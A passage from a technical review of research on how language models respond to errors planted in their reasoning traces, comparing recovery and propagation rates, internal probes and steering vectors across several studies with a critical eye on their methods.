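Steering back is harder to classify. The model calculates with 744, but nothing in the problem calls for subtracting 97. The network needs information about the right answer from somewhere other than 744 to arrive at 97, so this doesn't count as trust either. Kang and colleagues recorded a real case in GPT-OSS-20B. In the working for 252 + 175, the model wrote 252 + 500 − 325, which includes a wrong 500 but still equals the correct 427.

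A model may also carry the error to the end of its trace, write a wrong result there, and still give the user the right answer.

### Wrong equations in short school problems

*Fragile Thoughts* gave 13 models the first steps of a solution to a GSM8K problem and asked them to finish it. In the arithmetic-error condition, a program changed the result of one equation, for example to 9 × 4 = 15. Each model completed 100 problems, once from the correct opening and once from the corrupted one. Average accuracy fell from 96.4 to 78.4 percent, but the models differed greatly:

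| Model | Accuracy after a correct opening | Accuracy after a wrong equation |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | 80% | 22% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 95% | 39% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96% | 61% |
| Ministral 8B | 98% | 69% |
| GPT-4o mini | 98% | 73% |
| Mistral Large | 97% | 89% |
| GPT 5.2 | 99% | 92% |
| Qwen3 235B | 99% | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98% | 99% |

The first five models in the table lost 41 points on average. The other eight models in the study, four of which are also in the table, lost an average of 4. The average drop across all 13 was 18 points, but hardly any of the models had a drop close to that.

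Larger models seem to be less affected by a planted error, but the study can't separate the effect of size from other differences between the models. The 13 models were also trained differently, and the study did not examine the effect of training separately. The analysis of size uses guesses for the closed models' parameter counts, because the companies behind them don't publish the numbers.

Two models corrected the same planted error in different ways. In the problem, Jethro has $20, and Carmen has $7 less than twice that amount. The corrupted solution gave Carmen's money as 40 − 7 = 89. Gemini 3 Flash wrote the correct 33 and noted the "typo". Mistral Large wrote that it would review the partial solution, then worked through the whole problem again and wrote 40 − 7 = 33 without mentioning the 89.

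Mistral Large's reply counts as a silent bypass, but the model wrote out the new calculation in full, so the later steps could copy 33 from the text. A silent bypass therefore doesn't always mean that the network worked out the rest of the answer internally.

### Wrong steps in long traces

Developers train reasoning models to write a long trace, often called thinking, before a separate reply to the user. Von Recum and colleagues tested nine such models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and found that the models recovered from most edits.

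They cut each trace at 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent of its length and made one of seven edits at that point. Two edits were harmless, a paraphrase and a correct step from another model. Two added noise, either random characters or a paragraph from Wikipedia. The other three were misleading: a wrong reasoning step, a false mathematical fact, or the opening of a trace on an unrelated topic. The models wrote 2.9 million continuations across mathematics, science and logic.

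The best comparison for a wrong step is a correct one, because the same outside model wrote both. These are the recovery rates in mathematics for five of the models:

| Model | Correct step at 10% | Wrong step at 10% | Correct step at 90% | Wrong step at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 85.1% | 81.6% | 96.2% | 93.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 97.4% | 96.8% | 99.4% | 99.2% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 93.3% | 91.7% | 99.2% | 99.0% |
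| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 99.0% | 98.8% | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| QwQ-32B | 99.4% | 99.4% | 98.9% | 98.7% |

The planted error itself lowered the smallest model's score by about 3 points and the other models' scores by less than 2. Most of the smallest model's failures would probably have occurred after a correct step too.

These rates may overstate how well the models handle wrong values. The outside model was supposed to write a plausible but false step, but it sometimes failed to. In one problem, putting a 5 in front of a two-digit number gives a result 12 less than nine times that number. The paper's example of a wrong step says that 500 plus the number is 12 less than nine times the number, which is correct. Also, a wrong step may not contain a value that the rest of the solution uses.

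Models sometimes recovered far less often from irrelevant text than from a wrong step. EXAONE-Deep-32B recovered only 48.7 percent of the time from an unrelated opening at the 10 percent mark, and QwQ-32B recovered 76.5 percent of the time from a Wikipedia paragraph at the 90 percent mark.

The models often responded to an edit by expressing doubt. After a false statement about multiples of 9, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B wrote, "Wait, no, that's not quite right," and returned to the conditions in the problem. In unedited traces, 15.3 percent of sentences expressed doubt. The share rose sharply after most edits and returned to normal within about five sentences.

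Doubt was only slightly more common in continuations that reached the right answer than in those that didn't, so it doesn't guarantee recovery. Von Recum and colleagues also tried adding the word "Wait" after each edit in the logic problems. This raised the recovery rate by less than 1 point after a wrong step, but by 20.5 points after an unrelated opening at the 10 percent mark.

They also tested repeated errors in the logic problems, with a paragraph of the model's own reasoning between wrong steps. As the number of wrong steps rose from one to five, QwQ-32B's accuracy fell only from 99.8 to 99.1 percent, while the smallest model's fell from 63.4 to 45.6 percent.

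In another test, one model continued a trace that a different model had begun, and recovery depended mainly on the model that continued it. QwQ-32B recovered 97.1 percent of the time when it took over from the smallest model, while the smallest model recovered 67.1 percent of the time when it took over from QwQ-32B.

Models write extra text to recover from a planted error. A wrong step made the trace 9 to 32 percent longer in eight of nine models. The ninth, Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus, wrote almost five times as much, but it also did so after a correct step. An inserted Wikipedia paragraph lengthened the trace more, by at least 53 percent in every model and by 665 percent in the smallest.

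### Right answers after wrong thinking

Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, found that reasoning models often leave an error uncorrected in their thinking and still give the right answer. For each problem, the researchers had GPT-5 write the opening of a reasoning trace with an arithmetic error in the earliest plausible calculation. They placed this opening at the start of the tested model's thinking and let that model continue. The problems came from GSM8K and MATH500, a set of 500 harder mathematics problems.

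In one GSM8K problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each. The planted opening contained the error 3 + 4 = 6 for the number of eggs she uses. R1-32B is a 32-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek trained on the output of its reasoning model R1. It continued from the error with 16 − 6 = 10 and concluded that Janet earns $20. It then ended its thinking and wrote a reply with 3 + 4 = 7, 16 − 7 = 9 and an answer of $18. The reply did not mention the earlier result.

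The study compared three R1 models of different sizes with Qwen3-4B. On GSM8K, the R1 models gave the right answer after wrong thinking in 55 to 77 percent of cases, and corrected the error within their thinking in fewer than 6 percent. On MATH500, they gave the right answer after wrong thinking in 41 to 58 percent.

Qwen3-4B corrected itself in its thinking much more often, in 42.7 percent of GSM8K cases and 81.9 percent of MATH500 cases. In another 20.1 percent of GSM8K cases, it recovered only in the reply. For MATH500, the paper gives the reply-only rate as 10.8 percent in one place and 5.8 percent in another.

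Much of what Phan and colleagues call "hidden self-correction" is visible in the model's text. R1-32B wrote the whole solution again in its reply, where each later step could copy the numbers just before it. The main step where it had to either copy the earlier result or compute a new one was "3 + 4 =", where it wrote 7 although the trace above had 6.

The models might have remembered the answers from training, since both sets of problems are public. To test this, Phan and colleagues had GPT-5 rewrite the GSM8K problems with new numbers and settings, for example changing the eggs to 30 oranges. Silent recovery remained common, at 49 percent for Qwen3-4B and 69 to 72 percent for the R1 models.

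They also tested whether the models ignored their thinking and solved the problem again from the question. The table shows how often each model gave the right answer after wrong thinking in four versions of the GSM8K test:

| Version | Qwen3-4B | R1-8B | R1-14B | R1-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original test | 20.1% | 55.1% | 77.4% | 74.0% |
| Thinking ends right after the error | 80.5% | 67.3% | 77.6% | 80.1% |
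| Question hidden during the reply | 12.1% | 41.4% | 62.0% | 66.8% |
| Reply begins "Based on my thinking above," | 12.2% | 31.6% | 55.3% | 62.6% |

Phan and colleagues take the results with the question hidden as evidence that the models do not simply discard the trace. These results rule out solving the problem from the question alone, but they fit recomputation from the earlier written steps, because the trace usually repeats the numbers a model needs. In the egg problem, the trace still contains 16, 3 and 4, and the model's reply starts from them.

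When the thinking ends right after the planted error, the model can't make a spoken correction in its thinking, so every right answer counts as a silent recovery. Qwen3-4B gave the right answer 80.5 percent of the time in this version, compared with about 63 percent in the original test, counting both spoken and silent recoveries. Continuing to think seems to have hurt it on these easy problems, perhaps because it built more wrong results on the planted one.

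The models rarely recovered from their own mistakes. On unedited GSM8K problems, R1-8B's thinking reached a wrong conclusion 17.5 percent of the time, and its reply corrected only about one in nine of these. Phan and colleagues infer that, on ordinary traces, the models do not use their ability to detect errors. A simpler explanation is that a model that misreads a problem will probably misread it again in the reply. A planted error such as 3 + 4 = 6 is easy to correct because the model would hardly ever make it itself.

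### An internal signal linked to recovery

Phan and colleagues then looked for a difference inside the network between replies that recovered from an error and replies that had nothing to correct. For 1,000 GSM8K questions, they compared a run with correct thinking and a run with wrong thinking, both of which ended in the right answer. They averaged the internal states over the tokens of each reply and took the mean difference at a given layer:

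v = average over questions of (state after wrong thinking − state after correct thinking)

They call v the critique vector. When they converted it into scores for the words in the vocabulary, the highest-scoring words for Qwen3-4B included "wrongly" and "Nope", and those for R1-32B included "Wait" and "however".

Adding the vector to Qwen3-4B's internal states while the model was writing raised its accuracy on GSM8K problems with planted errors from 77 to nearly 90 percent. Subtracting it instead lowered accuracy to just above 50 percent. Adding the vector also made the models about 5 points better at finding the wrong step in flawed solutions from ProcessBench, a separate test set. The vector for the word "wrong" had only small and inconsistent effects.

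It is less clear that the vector represents error detection. The two kinds of run also differ in the text above the reply, since only one contains false arithmetic. Phan and colleagues trained a probe to separate the two kinds, then tested it on runs in which both the thinking and the reply were wrong. The probe labelled 64 to 68 percent of these as recoveries, although a probe that responded only to recovery should have rejected nearly all of them. It labelled nearly 99 percent or more of the real recoveries correctly, so it seems to respond partly to the recovery and partly to the corrupted text.

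A new probe, trained only on runs with planted errors, separated successful from failed recoveries well. But its inputs were internal states from the finished replies, which already contained different numbers in the two groups, so the probe could have detected the result of the recovery instead of its cause. The experiments that added and subtracted the vector are stronger evidence because they changed how often the model recovered, though they do not show where the network got the correct number.

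### Why the recovery rates differ

**Reasoning training** can't explain the whole gap, because the same model did well in one study and much worse in another. R1-Distill-Llama-8B recovered after 92 to 99 percent of the wrong steps in von Recum and colleagues' mathematics problems. Phan and colleagues, who call it R1-8B, found that it reached the right answer on GSM8K at most 61 percent of the time after a planted error. Llama 3.1 8B, a version without this training, also scored 61 percent in *Fragile Thoughts*.

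Part of the difference comes from the choice of problems. Von Recum and colleagues kept only problems that all their models had solved, whereas in the other study R1-8B solved 84 percent of the unedited GSM8K problems. Models without reasoning training can also keep most planted errors out of their answers. In Jia and Mu's test, Gemma-2-9B carried only 3.9 percent of planted errors in GSM8K problems into its answer.

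Reasoning training probably still helps. Jia and Mu's reasoning-trained model carried fewer errors forward overall than their other two models. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026) found that four models without such training corrected fewer than 40 percent of errors, even when shown where the errors were. Showing a model more errors may not be enough to teach it to correct them. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) reports that training on artificial errors did not teach self-correction, even when the examples covered a wide range of plausible mistakes.

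A model has more chances to check its work when it has more left to write. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) edited only the first 100 tokens of each solution, partly to leave room for recovery. In the egg problem, R1-32B had only two calculations left in its thinking after the planted error. In an example from *Self-Correction Bench*, the model's reply to 1 + 1 already begins with "The answer is 3", which leaves nothing to work out, and the model stops there.

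But models don't always recover from an error just because they have room to keep writing. The small models in *Fragile Thoughts* could have redone the calculation, as Mistral Large did, but often didn't. The R1 models in von Recum and colleagues' study recovered more often from late errors than from early ones, even though they had less left to write. When a late error appeared, most of the correct solution was already in the text above it.

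The clearest evidence that the kind of error matters comes from another condition in *Fragile Thoughts*, which left the correct equation in place and added a false claim about it. One solution stated that three quarters of 4,000 is 3,000, and then that the problem's author thinks it is −8,528. Accuracy fell by only 2.8 points, compared with 18 when the wrong result replaced the right one. Some of the false claims were absurd and easy to dismiss, and the models still had the correct value to copy.

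The same difference may explain much of the near-complete recovery in long traces. Von Recum and colleagues added wrong steps to the end of a correct trace, so the earlier results stayed in the text. In *Fragile Thoughts* and in Phan and colleagues' test, the wrong number replaced a result that the next step needed, so the model had to redo that calculation to avoid using the wrong number.

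## Why do models follow their written steps on some tasks and ignore them on others?

Jia and Mu argue that the difference depends on difficulty, and that a model tends to get past a planted error when the task is easy for it and to follow the error when the task is hard. They tested this mainly on Gemma-2-9B-IT, a chat model from Google with 9 billion parameters, using problems from GSM8K, the MMLU exams and BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a collection of reasoning tasks that range from spotting sarcasm to multistep arithmetic. Gemma solved 7,691 of the problems in at least three written steps. They edited these solutions and obtained 21,238 labelled continuations.

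There were seven kinds of edit, two numerical ones for GSM8K and five text edits for the other sets. The table gives the share of continuations that ended in a wrong answer, which Jia and Mu count as propagation:

| Kind of edit | What it does | GSM8K | MMLU | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed number | Turns 5 + 3 = 8 into 5 + 7 = 12 | 8.6% | | |
| Swapped operator | Puts a minus sign in place of a plus sign | 2.6% | | |
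| Confident assertion | States a wrong answer as certain | | 31.0% | 43.8% |
| Wrong elimination | Rules out the right answer | | 26.4% | 43.4% |
| Reversed logic | Turns a conclusion around | | 24.5% | 43.5% |
| False analogy | Adds a misleading comparison | | 20.5% | 41.3% |
| Contradicted premise | Denies a fact | | 8.5% | 32.4% |
| **All edits** | | **3.9%** | **22.3%** | **40.9%** |
| Accuracy without edits | | 86.5% | 74.8% | 57.9% |

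### Separating difficulty from the kind of edit

The rates of 3.9 and 40.9 percent are not directly comparable, because GSM8K and BBH have no edit in common. The five text edits allow a fairer comparison, and each propagated more often on BBH than on MMLU, by 13 to 24 percentage points. Differences within MMLU follow the same pattern. Gemma got 93 percent of the high-school psychology questions right and carried 7.5 percent of the errors into its answers. In college mathematics, with the same question format and edits, it got 36 percent right and carried over 52.2 percent of the errors.

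To compare GSM8K with a hard task, Jia and Mu tested the missing combinations of edit type and task. They reworded the text edits to state a wrong number and used them on GSM8K. They also made numerical edits in BBH's multistep arithmetic problems, which are long expressions with brackets.

| | GSM8K | BBH multistep arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical edits | 3.9% | 64.5% |
| Text edits | 6.5% | 18.6% |

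Both kinds of edit propagated more often on the harder problems, by 60.6 percentage points for numerical edits and 12.1 for text edits. On those problems, Gemma usually propagated a corrupted calculation but rarely a false remark, a difference of 45.9 points. Even a number that was off by one propagated 68.1 percent of the time. In two other BBH tasks, on true-or-false expressions and on counting objects, numerical edits propagated slightly less often than text edits. Jia and Mu suggest that the changed numbers were irrelevant to those tasks.

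They still conclude that difficulty matters far more than the kind of edit. In a regression on 28,584 continuations, difficulty accounted for 98.8 percent of the explained variation and the kind of edit for 0.8 percent. However, the hardest level in this regression contained only numerical edits, so the regression could not measure the 45.9-point gap. A rough calculation from the published rates also suggests that the regression explains only about a ninth of the total variation in outcomes, though low figures are common for yes-or-no data.

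The low rate on GSM8K depends partly on the mix of edits, almost four in five of which swapped an operator. If such an edit turns 5 + 3 = 8 into 5 − 3 = 8, the correct result is still in the text and the model can copy it. *Fragile Thoughts* instead replaced the right result with a wrong one, which greatly lowered the accuracy of the smaller models.

### Two other models

Jia and Mu repeated the experiment with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model. The table shows propagation rates, with each model's accuracy on the unedited problems in brackets:

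| Model | GSM8K | MMLU | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B-IT | 3.9% (86.5%) | 22.3% (74.8%) | 40.9% (57.9%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 12.4% (55.3%) | 62.8% (40.8%) | 65.5% (40.1%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 5.1% (38.5%) | 2.7% (52.4%) | 16.8% (20.2%) |

Llama's propagation rates followed the same order across the sets as Gemma's. With numerical edits alone, Llama's rate was about 12 percent on GSM8K and about 78 percent on multistep arithmetic. Its rates were also higher than Gemma's on every set, which Jia and Mu take as a sign that propagation depends on how hard a task is for the particular model.

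Llama's low accuracy makes that comparison doubtful. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024) measured many models with and without a trace, and reports that Llama 3.1 8B scored 85.4 percent on GSM8K and 72.6 percent on MMLU. For Gemma, the two studies agree to within 3 points. So the prompts or the program that read the answers may have made the tasks look harder for Llama than they are. If the program misread answers, it would also have counted some correct continuations as propagation.

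When an edit asserted a wrong answer to a GSM8K problem, Llama unexpectedly stopped without writing anything more in 97.7 percent of cases, apparently treating the assertion as the final answer. Jia and Mu leave these cases out of their main results because the model was deferring to a claim rather than using a planted value.

The DeepSeek model propagated far fewer errors, and its propagation rate did not vary consistently with its accuracy. The rate was lowest on MMLU, where accuracy was highest, but it was also low on GSM8K, where the model solved only 38.5 percent of the problems. Jia and Mu attribute the low rates to the model's reasoning training, which they think made it check its steps. They required at least four steps in each reply, which probably removed many of the easier MMLU questions.

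This model may instead have copied the correct result from its thinking. Jia and Mu edited the numbered steps in its reply, which come after the thinking. If the thinking was still in the context, it would usually have contained the correct result.

Reasoning training may help a model find errors in some subjects but not in others. Von Recum and colleagues asked several models to locate the first mistake in flawed solutions. In multistep arithmetic, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B located 89.4 percent of the mistakes, while GPT-4, which has no reasoning training, located 44.0 percent. In logical deduction, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B located 31.4 percent and GPT-4 located 40.7 percent.

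### How reliable are the labels and probes?

The judge, the language model Claude Haiku, had instructions to count a continuation as a spoken correction if the tested model went on calculating with the right value, even if it didn't mention the error. In one BBH problem, the planted step was that "not(True)" is true. Gemma then treated "not(True)" as false without mentioning the planted claim. Under its instructions, Haiku had to count this as a spoken correction, but the two human annotators called it a bypass.

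Annotators counted 86 of 119 sampled continuations labeled "correction" as bypasses. The published correction rate of 36.3 percent on MMLU is therefore probably much too high.

The propagation label is more reliable because it depends only on whether the final answer is wrong. Human annotators agreed with 96.2 percent of these labels. Jia and Mu stress that the label stayed the same under all four versions of the judge's instructions, but this is weaker evidence. The label could not have changed, because they had the judge relabel only the continuations that had not propagated the error.

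Most of the mistakes were in BBH. The annotators rejected 14 of 35 propagation labels there, usually because the scoring program had mistaken a stray letter "A" for the model's answer. In a random sample, they found propagation in 6 of 25 BBH continuations (the automatic labels had 11), 4 of 27 MMLU continuations and none of 8 GSM8K continuations. The order of the test sets is the same, but the differences are smaller, and the sample is too small to measure them well. This scoring problem does not affect multistep arithmetic, where the answers are whole numbers.

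Jia and Mu also trained probes to predict the outcome from Gemma's internal states around the edit. The best one distinguished propagation from the other outcomes with 86.2 percent accuracy. Another detected bypasses with 79.4 percent accuracy, about 12 points better than always choosing the more common label.

These scores depend heavily on the labels. A three-way probe was 99.9 percent accurate with an earlier set of labels, based on keywords such as "wait", but only 75.0 percent accurate with the judge's labels. The keyword labels were closely tied to the kind of edit, so the first probe had mostly learned to recognise the edits. On 198 continuations with human labels, the bypass probe was right 66.7 percent of the time, while always answering "bypass" would have been right 60.6 percent of the time.

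A probe can predict a model's behaviour without finding anything that controls it. To test for control, Jia and Mu added the propagation probe's direction to Gemma's internal states while it wrote. In 11,556 generations, this had no more effect than adding random directions. A stronger version with eight directions changed the outcome in 14 of 57 cases that had propagated the error, and had almost no effect on cases that had bypassed it. The probes may be responding to signs of a difficult question, and they don't show where the model gets its numbers.

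### Is the trace unnecessary on easy tasks?

Jia and Mu call the trace "decorative" on easy tasks, because the model reaches the right answer whatever the edited step contains. If the trace were only decoration, Gemma should do about as well on GSM8K without one. The accuracy figures from *To CoT or not to CoT?* show the opposite:

| Test set | Gemma without a trace | Gemma with a trace | Propagation rate in Jia and Mu |
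|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 24.9% | 89.2% | 3.9% |
| MMLU | 71.4% | 73.8% | 22.3% |
| BBH | 50.8% | 58.7% | 40.9% |

Gemma needs its written steps most on GSM8K, which is also where it follows errors planted in them least. A model can depend on its written steps without depending on every number in them, because a single step is often easy to redo.

A model that continues from an edited trace can still derive the answer again from the question, because the question remains in the context. Jia and Mu argue that this setup prevents that. In their example, a woman with 5 apples buys 3 more, and the edited trace has her buying 7, for a total of 12. If the model continues with "So she has 8 apples total", it may have read the 3 in the question and added it to 5, or it may have copied a correct number from elsewhere in the text. Their experiment can't distinguish between the two.

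Models may have less reason to return to the original problem in multistep arithmetic than in word problems. People usually solve a long expression by working out one part at a time and rewriting the expression after each step, so each new line replaces the one before. A model that works this way will rarely need anything except the last line, so an error there will spread. In a word problem, every number has a meaning, and the model may return to the story several times. This could explain part of the gap between 3.9 and 64.5 percent, but no experiment has tested it directly.

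Most MMLU questions ask for knowledge, and Gemma can usually answer them without a reasoning trace. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) reports that on such questions, probes and forced early answers were often right from the start of the trace, well before the text revealed an answer. On harder tasks, their accuracy rose along with the information in the text. So when Gemma changed its MMLU answer after reading in the edited trace that option B was clearly correct, it was giving in to a claim rather than copying an intermediate value it needed.

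Difficulty is also hard to separate from lucky guessing. Jia and Mu measure difficulty by the model's own accuracy, which depends on both how hard the task is and how competent the model is. They edited only traces that had led to a correct answer, and on hard multiple-choice questions many correct answers are guesses. Suppose Gemma can solve some questions and picks one of four options at random on the rest. To score 36 percent in college mathematics, it would solve about 15 percent of the questions and guess another 21 percent correctly. More than half of the edited traces would then have ended in a lucky guess, and almost any change to the text could have changed the answer.

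Jia and Mu looked for evidence that the models had used the planted content. On BBH, continuations with a wrong answer repeated 1.7 percent of the tokens that the edit had introduced, compared with 0.8 percent in bypasses. The difference is in the expected direction, but the overlap is too small to rule out guesses. The result for multistep arithmetic is stronger, because lucky guesses are rare when the answer can be any whole number.

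### Tasks that a model cannot do without a trace

*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) proves that on some tasks a model has to use what it writes. A network has a fixed number of layers, so in one run it can carry out only a limited number of operations that depend on each other, however long the input is. The paper defines a task's ceiling as the best accuracy that any fixed-depth computation can reach on it.

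If someone replaces the trace with text that does not depend on its content, such as a row of dots, the earlier runs no longer contribute anything to the answer. Only a fixed number of runs remain, and the accuracy cannot exceed the ceiling. Therefore:

accuracy lost ≥ accuracy with the trace − ceiling

In one task, He and colleagues trained small networks to combine a long series of rearrangements of five objects into a single rearrangement. There are 60 possible results. The networks wrote the combined result after each item, so each new result required only one more operation. They solved series of 8 to 128 items this way. When the researchers erased the written results before the answer, accuracy fell to chance, which is 1 in 60.

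For ordinary mathematics problems, the limit on what a model can solve without a written trace is unknown. Erasing the trace lowered the accuracy of open reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters by 52 to 82 percentage points on MATH500 and on problems from AIME, an American school competition. The proof concerns inputs that can grow without limit, so it does not show that any particular one of these problems needs a trace. A model may be able to solve a short problem in a single run.

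A model can need a trace without having to accept every value in it. In the rearrangement task, a model that finds a wrong result in the last line could go back one line and apply the last item again. The theorem rules out solving the task with no trace at all, while a planted error tests whether the model can do without one value. On GSM8K, how much a model needs the trace can differ greatly from how much it needs a single value in it.

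### Wrong traces for easy sums

If models ignore their traces whenever they can solve a problem without them, a wrong trace should not make them less accurate on easy sums. Dalton tested this with two versions of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, one after supervised training on example answers and one after further training that included reinforcement learning. Without a trace, they scored 99 and 98 percent on 100 sums with two-digit or four-digit numbers.

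When the supervised version wrote out its steps, it reached a wrong answer on 10 sums that both versions could solve unaided. Dalton gave each version these complete wrong traces and let it add the final answer. The supervised version repeated the wrong answer all 10 times. The further-trained version repeated it 7 times and gave the right answer 3 times.

Both versions could have computed the answer from the question, as Gemma may have done on GSM8K, but they mostly followed the text. In Dalton's test, only the final answer was missing, but Jia and Mu planted their last errors three quarters of the way through a trace, so Gemma usually had steps left in which to return to the question. The errors in Dalton's traces were also consistent with each other, because the model had built its later steps on its own mistake, whereas a single planted error usually contradicts the correct lines around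 it.

The supervised version's score of 10 out of 10 is less surprising because it had written these traces itself and had already given the same wrong answers at the end of them. The other version's 7 out of 10 is more informative because it was reading another model's work. With so few sums, a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in five, so it does not show that further training made the model less likely to follow the traces. Dalton reports no reliable difference in how the two versions responded to traces in general.

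Accuracy fell even more, to between 17 and 22 percent, when Dalton cut the traces off after two thirds and asked for the answer immediately, although most of the traces came from correct solutions. Dalton suggests that a partial calculation makes the model more likely to give one of the intermediate numbers. A model may therefore be able to compute an answer from the question but fail to do so when other numbers are in its context.

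Studies differ on whether early or late errors do more harm. In Jia and Mu's experiment, propagation was 33.5 percent for early edits and 22.5 percent for late ones, and von Recum and colleagues also found early edits more disruptive. But *Not All Errors Are Created Equal* (2025) reports that numerical errors in GSM8K traces lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B by 14.64 percent at the second step and by 51.69 percent at the last. The last step may be a special case, because an error there changes the number the model is about to output.

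Having more steps left does not always help. Jia and Mu found that the wrong value propagated in 19.7 percent of cases with one or two steps remaining and in 41.0 percent with nine or more. Each additional step is another chance to use the wrong value, which may explain the increase. Difficulty is unlikely to explain it, because the harder tasks, particularly in BBH, typically had short traces.

*Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) gives another example of models following outdated text when the correct information is available. The models moved files in a small simulated file system and had to leave locked files alone. Sometimes a message announced that a file's lock had changed, without stating whether the file was now locked or unlocked. The prompt always included the full history, so a model could work out the file's current state by reversing its previous one.

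In one test, Qwen3-8B had correctly noted that a file was unlocked, and then a new message meant that the file was locked. When the model gave its command without reasoning again, it moved the locked file in 31 of 75 cases with its old notes in the prompt, and in 10 of 75 after the researchers removed them. When the notes stayed in the prompt but the model reasoned again before the command, it moved the file in 21 of 75.

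Fresh reasoning can mislead a model too. Mouseli and Moayedi replaced the models' reasoning with reasoning written for a history in which one lock was in a different state. The models acted on the replacement, even though it contradicted the history in their prompt.

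## Which number does the final answer copy?

When a finished trace ends with a result, small language models usually copy that number as their final answer, even if the steps above it lead to a different one. Liu found this by editing finished traces for GSM8K problems and making three models answer immediately.

### Writing the steps and reading out the answer

A model that solves a problem in writing first generates the steps, then uses the finished trace to produce a final answer. For 204 + 443, it might write "644 + 3 = 647" in the first stage and "#### 647" in the second. A model may compute every step and still copy the final answer, so evidence about one stage doesn't settle what happens in the other.

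The stages are hard to separate if the model can keep writing, because it may solve the problem again. In *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026) tested this on competition problems from AIME 2025. After they deleted the trace, DeepSeek-V3.1 still solved 46.3 percent of the problems when it could write freely, but none when its reply had to continue from "Thus, the answer is". Liu's prefilled "####" is also meant to keep the model from solving the problem again.

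### One problem with different endings

Liu gave the first 500 GSM8K test problems to Qwen2.5-1.5B, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-2-2B. For each model, Liu edited only solutions to problems that the model had solved, which numbered 335 for Qwen and between 228 and 331 for Llama and Gemma.

Suppose a shop sells 48 pens on Monday and half as many on Tuesday. The trace reads "On Tuesday it sold 48 / 2 = 24 pens. In total it sold 48 + 24 = 72." The problem is invented, but the wrong numbers below follow Liu's rule of raising or lowering a value by about 30 percent:

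| Version | Text before the answer marker | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All numbers wrong | 62 / 3 = 17. 62 + 17 = 93. | 7.3% | 7.9% | 0.0% |
| Only the right answer kept | 62 / 3 = 17. 62 + 17 = 72. | 100% | 99.1% | 58.0% |
| Correct steps, wrong last number | 48 / 2 = 24. 48 + 24 = 93. | 7.6% | 8.4% | 1.0% |
| Correct steps, last number removed | 48 / 2 = 24. | 39.9% | 18.3% | 5.8% |
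| No trace | (nothing) | 10.6% | 1.9% | 1.4% |

The percentages show how many answers were right, and the sets of problems differ slightly between rows. When the right answer appeared more than once in a trace, Liu replaced every occurrence in the third version and cut the text before the first occurrence in the fourth version.

The first two versions differ only in whether the right answer appears, yet Qwen's accuracy rises from 7 to 100 percent when it does. Qwen must have copied the 72, because it can't have computed it from these steps, where 62 and 17 don't add up to 72. It can't usually have computed it from the question either, since it solved only about a tenth of the problems without a trace.

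Correct steps could not have raised a score of 100 percent, so Liu repeated the comparison with the base version of Qwen, which has not been trained as a chat assistant. The base model was right 73.5 percent of the time when only the answer in the trace was correct and 75.5 percent of the time when the whole trace was correct, a difference within the margin of error.

The third and fourth versions show that the model copies a written number even when it could calculate the answer. In the third, which has correct steps and a wrong last number, Qwen was right 7.6 percent of the time, about as often as when the steps were wrong too. In the other 92.4 percent of cases, it gave the wrong number from the trace. In the fourth, where Liu removed the end of the trace, Qwen finished 39.9 percent of the problems correctly. Qwen did much worse on the third version because there was a number to copy,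 even though that version contains everything in the fourth and, in this example, also includes the sum 48 + 24.

Qwen did almost four times as well with the fourth version as with no trace, so it must have used the remaining steps. The missing calculation was usually short. Liu found that in 237 problems, one operation on two numbers in the last remaining sentence would give the answer, as 48 + 24 does here. Qwen solved 45.1 percent of those problems and 22.5 percent of the other 71.

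Qwen's 39.9 percent accuracy probably understates how often it could calculate the answer. After the cut, the trace in the example ends with 24, which the model might copy as its answer. Liu does not report how often this happened. Adding a closing sentence without a number, "The answer is determined by the steps above", raised Qwen's accuracy to 46.1 percent and Gemma's from 5.8 to 21.3 percent.

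Liu leaves open how the network ends up copying. It might compute 72 internally and still output 93, or it might skip the sum when it finds a number that looks like the answer. The output is the same either way.

### Wrong answers added after right ones

In another experiment, Liu left the right answer, 72, in the trace and added a sentence with a wrong one, such as "Therefore, the answer is 45." A model that selected the correct result could still have copied 72 from the line before.

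Qwen and Llama copied the wrong number about 95 percent of the time when it differed from the right answer by one, and 87 to 88 percent of the time when it was a random number with the same number of digits. Repeating the right answer in the added sentence did not make the models less accurate, so the extra sentence did not by itself cause the errors.

The wording around the number mattered a great deal:

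| Text added after the trace | Qwen copied the wrong number | Llama copied the wrong number |
|---|---|---|
| A statement such as "Therefore, the answer is 45" | 89.3% | 87.7% |
| A revision such as "But wait, actually it should be 45" | 77.0% | 84.6% |
| The number alone | 44.8% | 26.0% |
| "Note: 45" | 20.6% | 33.9% |

Both models copied a number most reliably when the text presented it as the answer, so being the last number is not enough. The models were partly deferring to a claim, like the confident assertions in Jia and Mu's experiment. But the answer marker doesn't have to be familiar. When Liu replaced "####" with invented markers such as "##FINAL##", the models copied the wrong number at least 90 percent of the time.

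Position still matters when the wording stays the same. Liu moved the step containing the right answer to different places in the trace and shuffled the other steps. Qwen was right 61.4 percent of the time with that step at the front, 68.5 percent with it three quarters of the way through, and 99.2 percent with it at the end. Most of the improvement came at the final position, right before the answer marker. Llama's accuracy also jumped there, from 76.7 to 96.3 percent. A general preference for recent text should produce a steadier rise.

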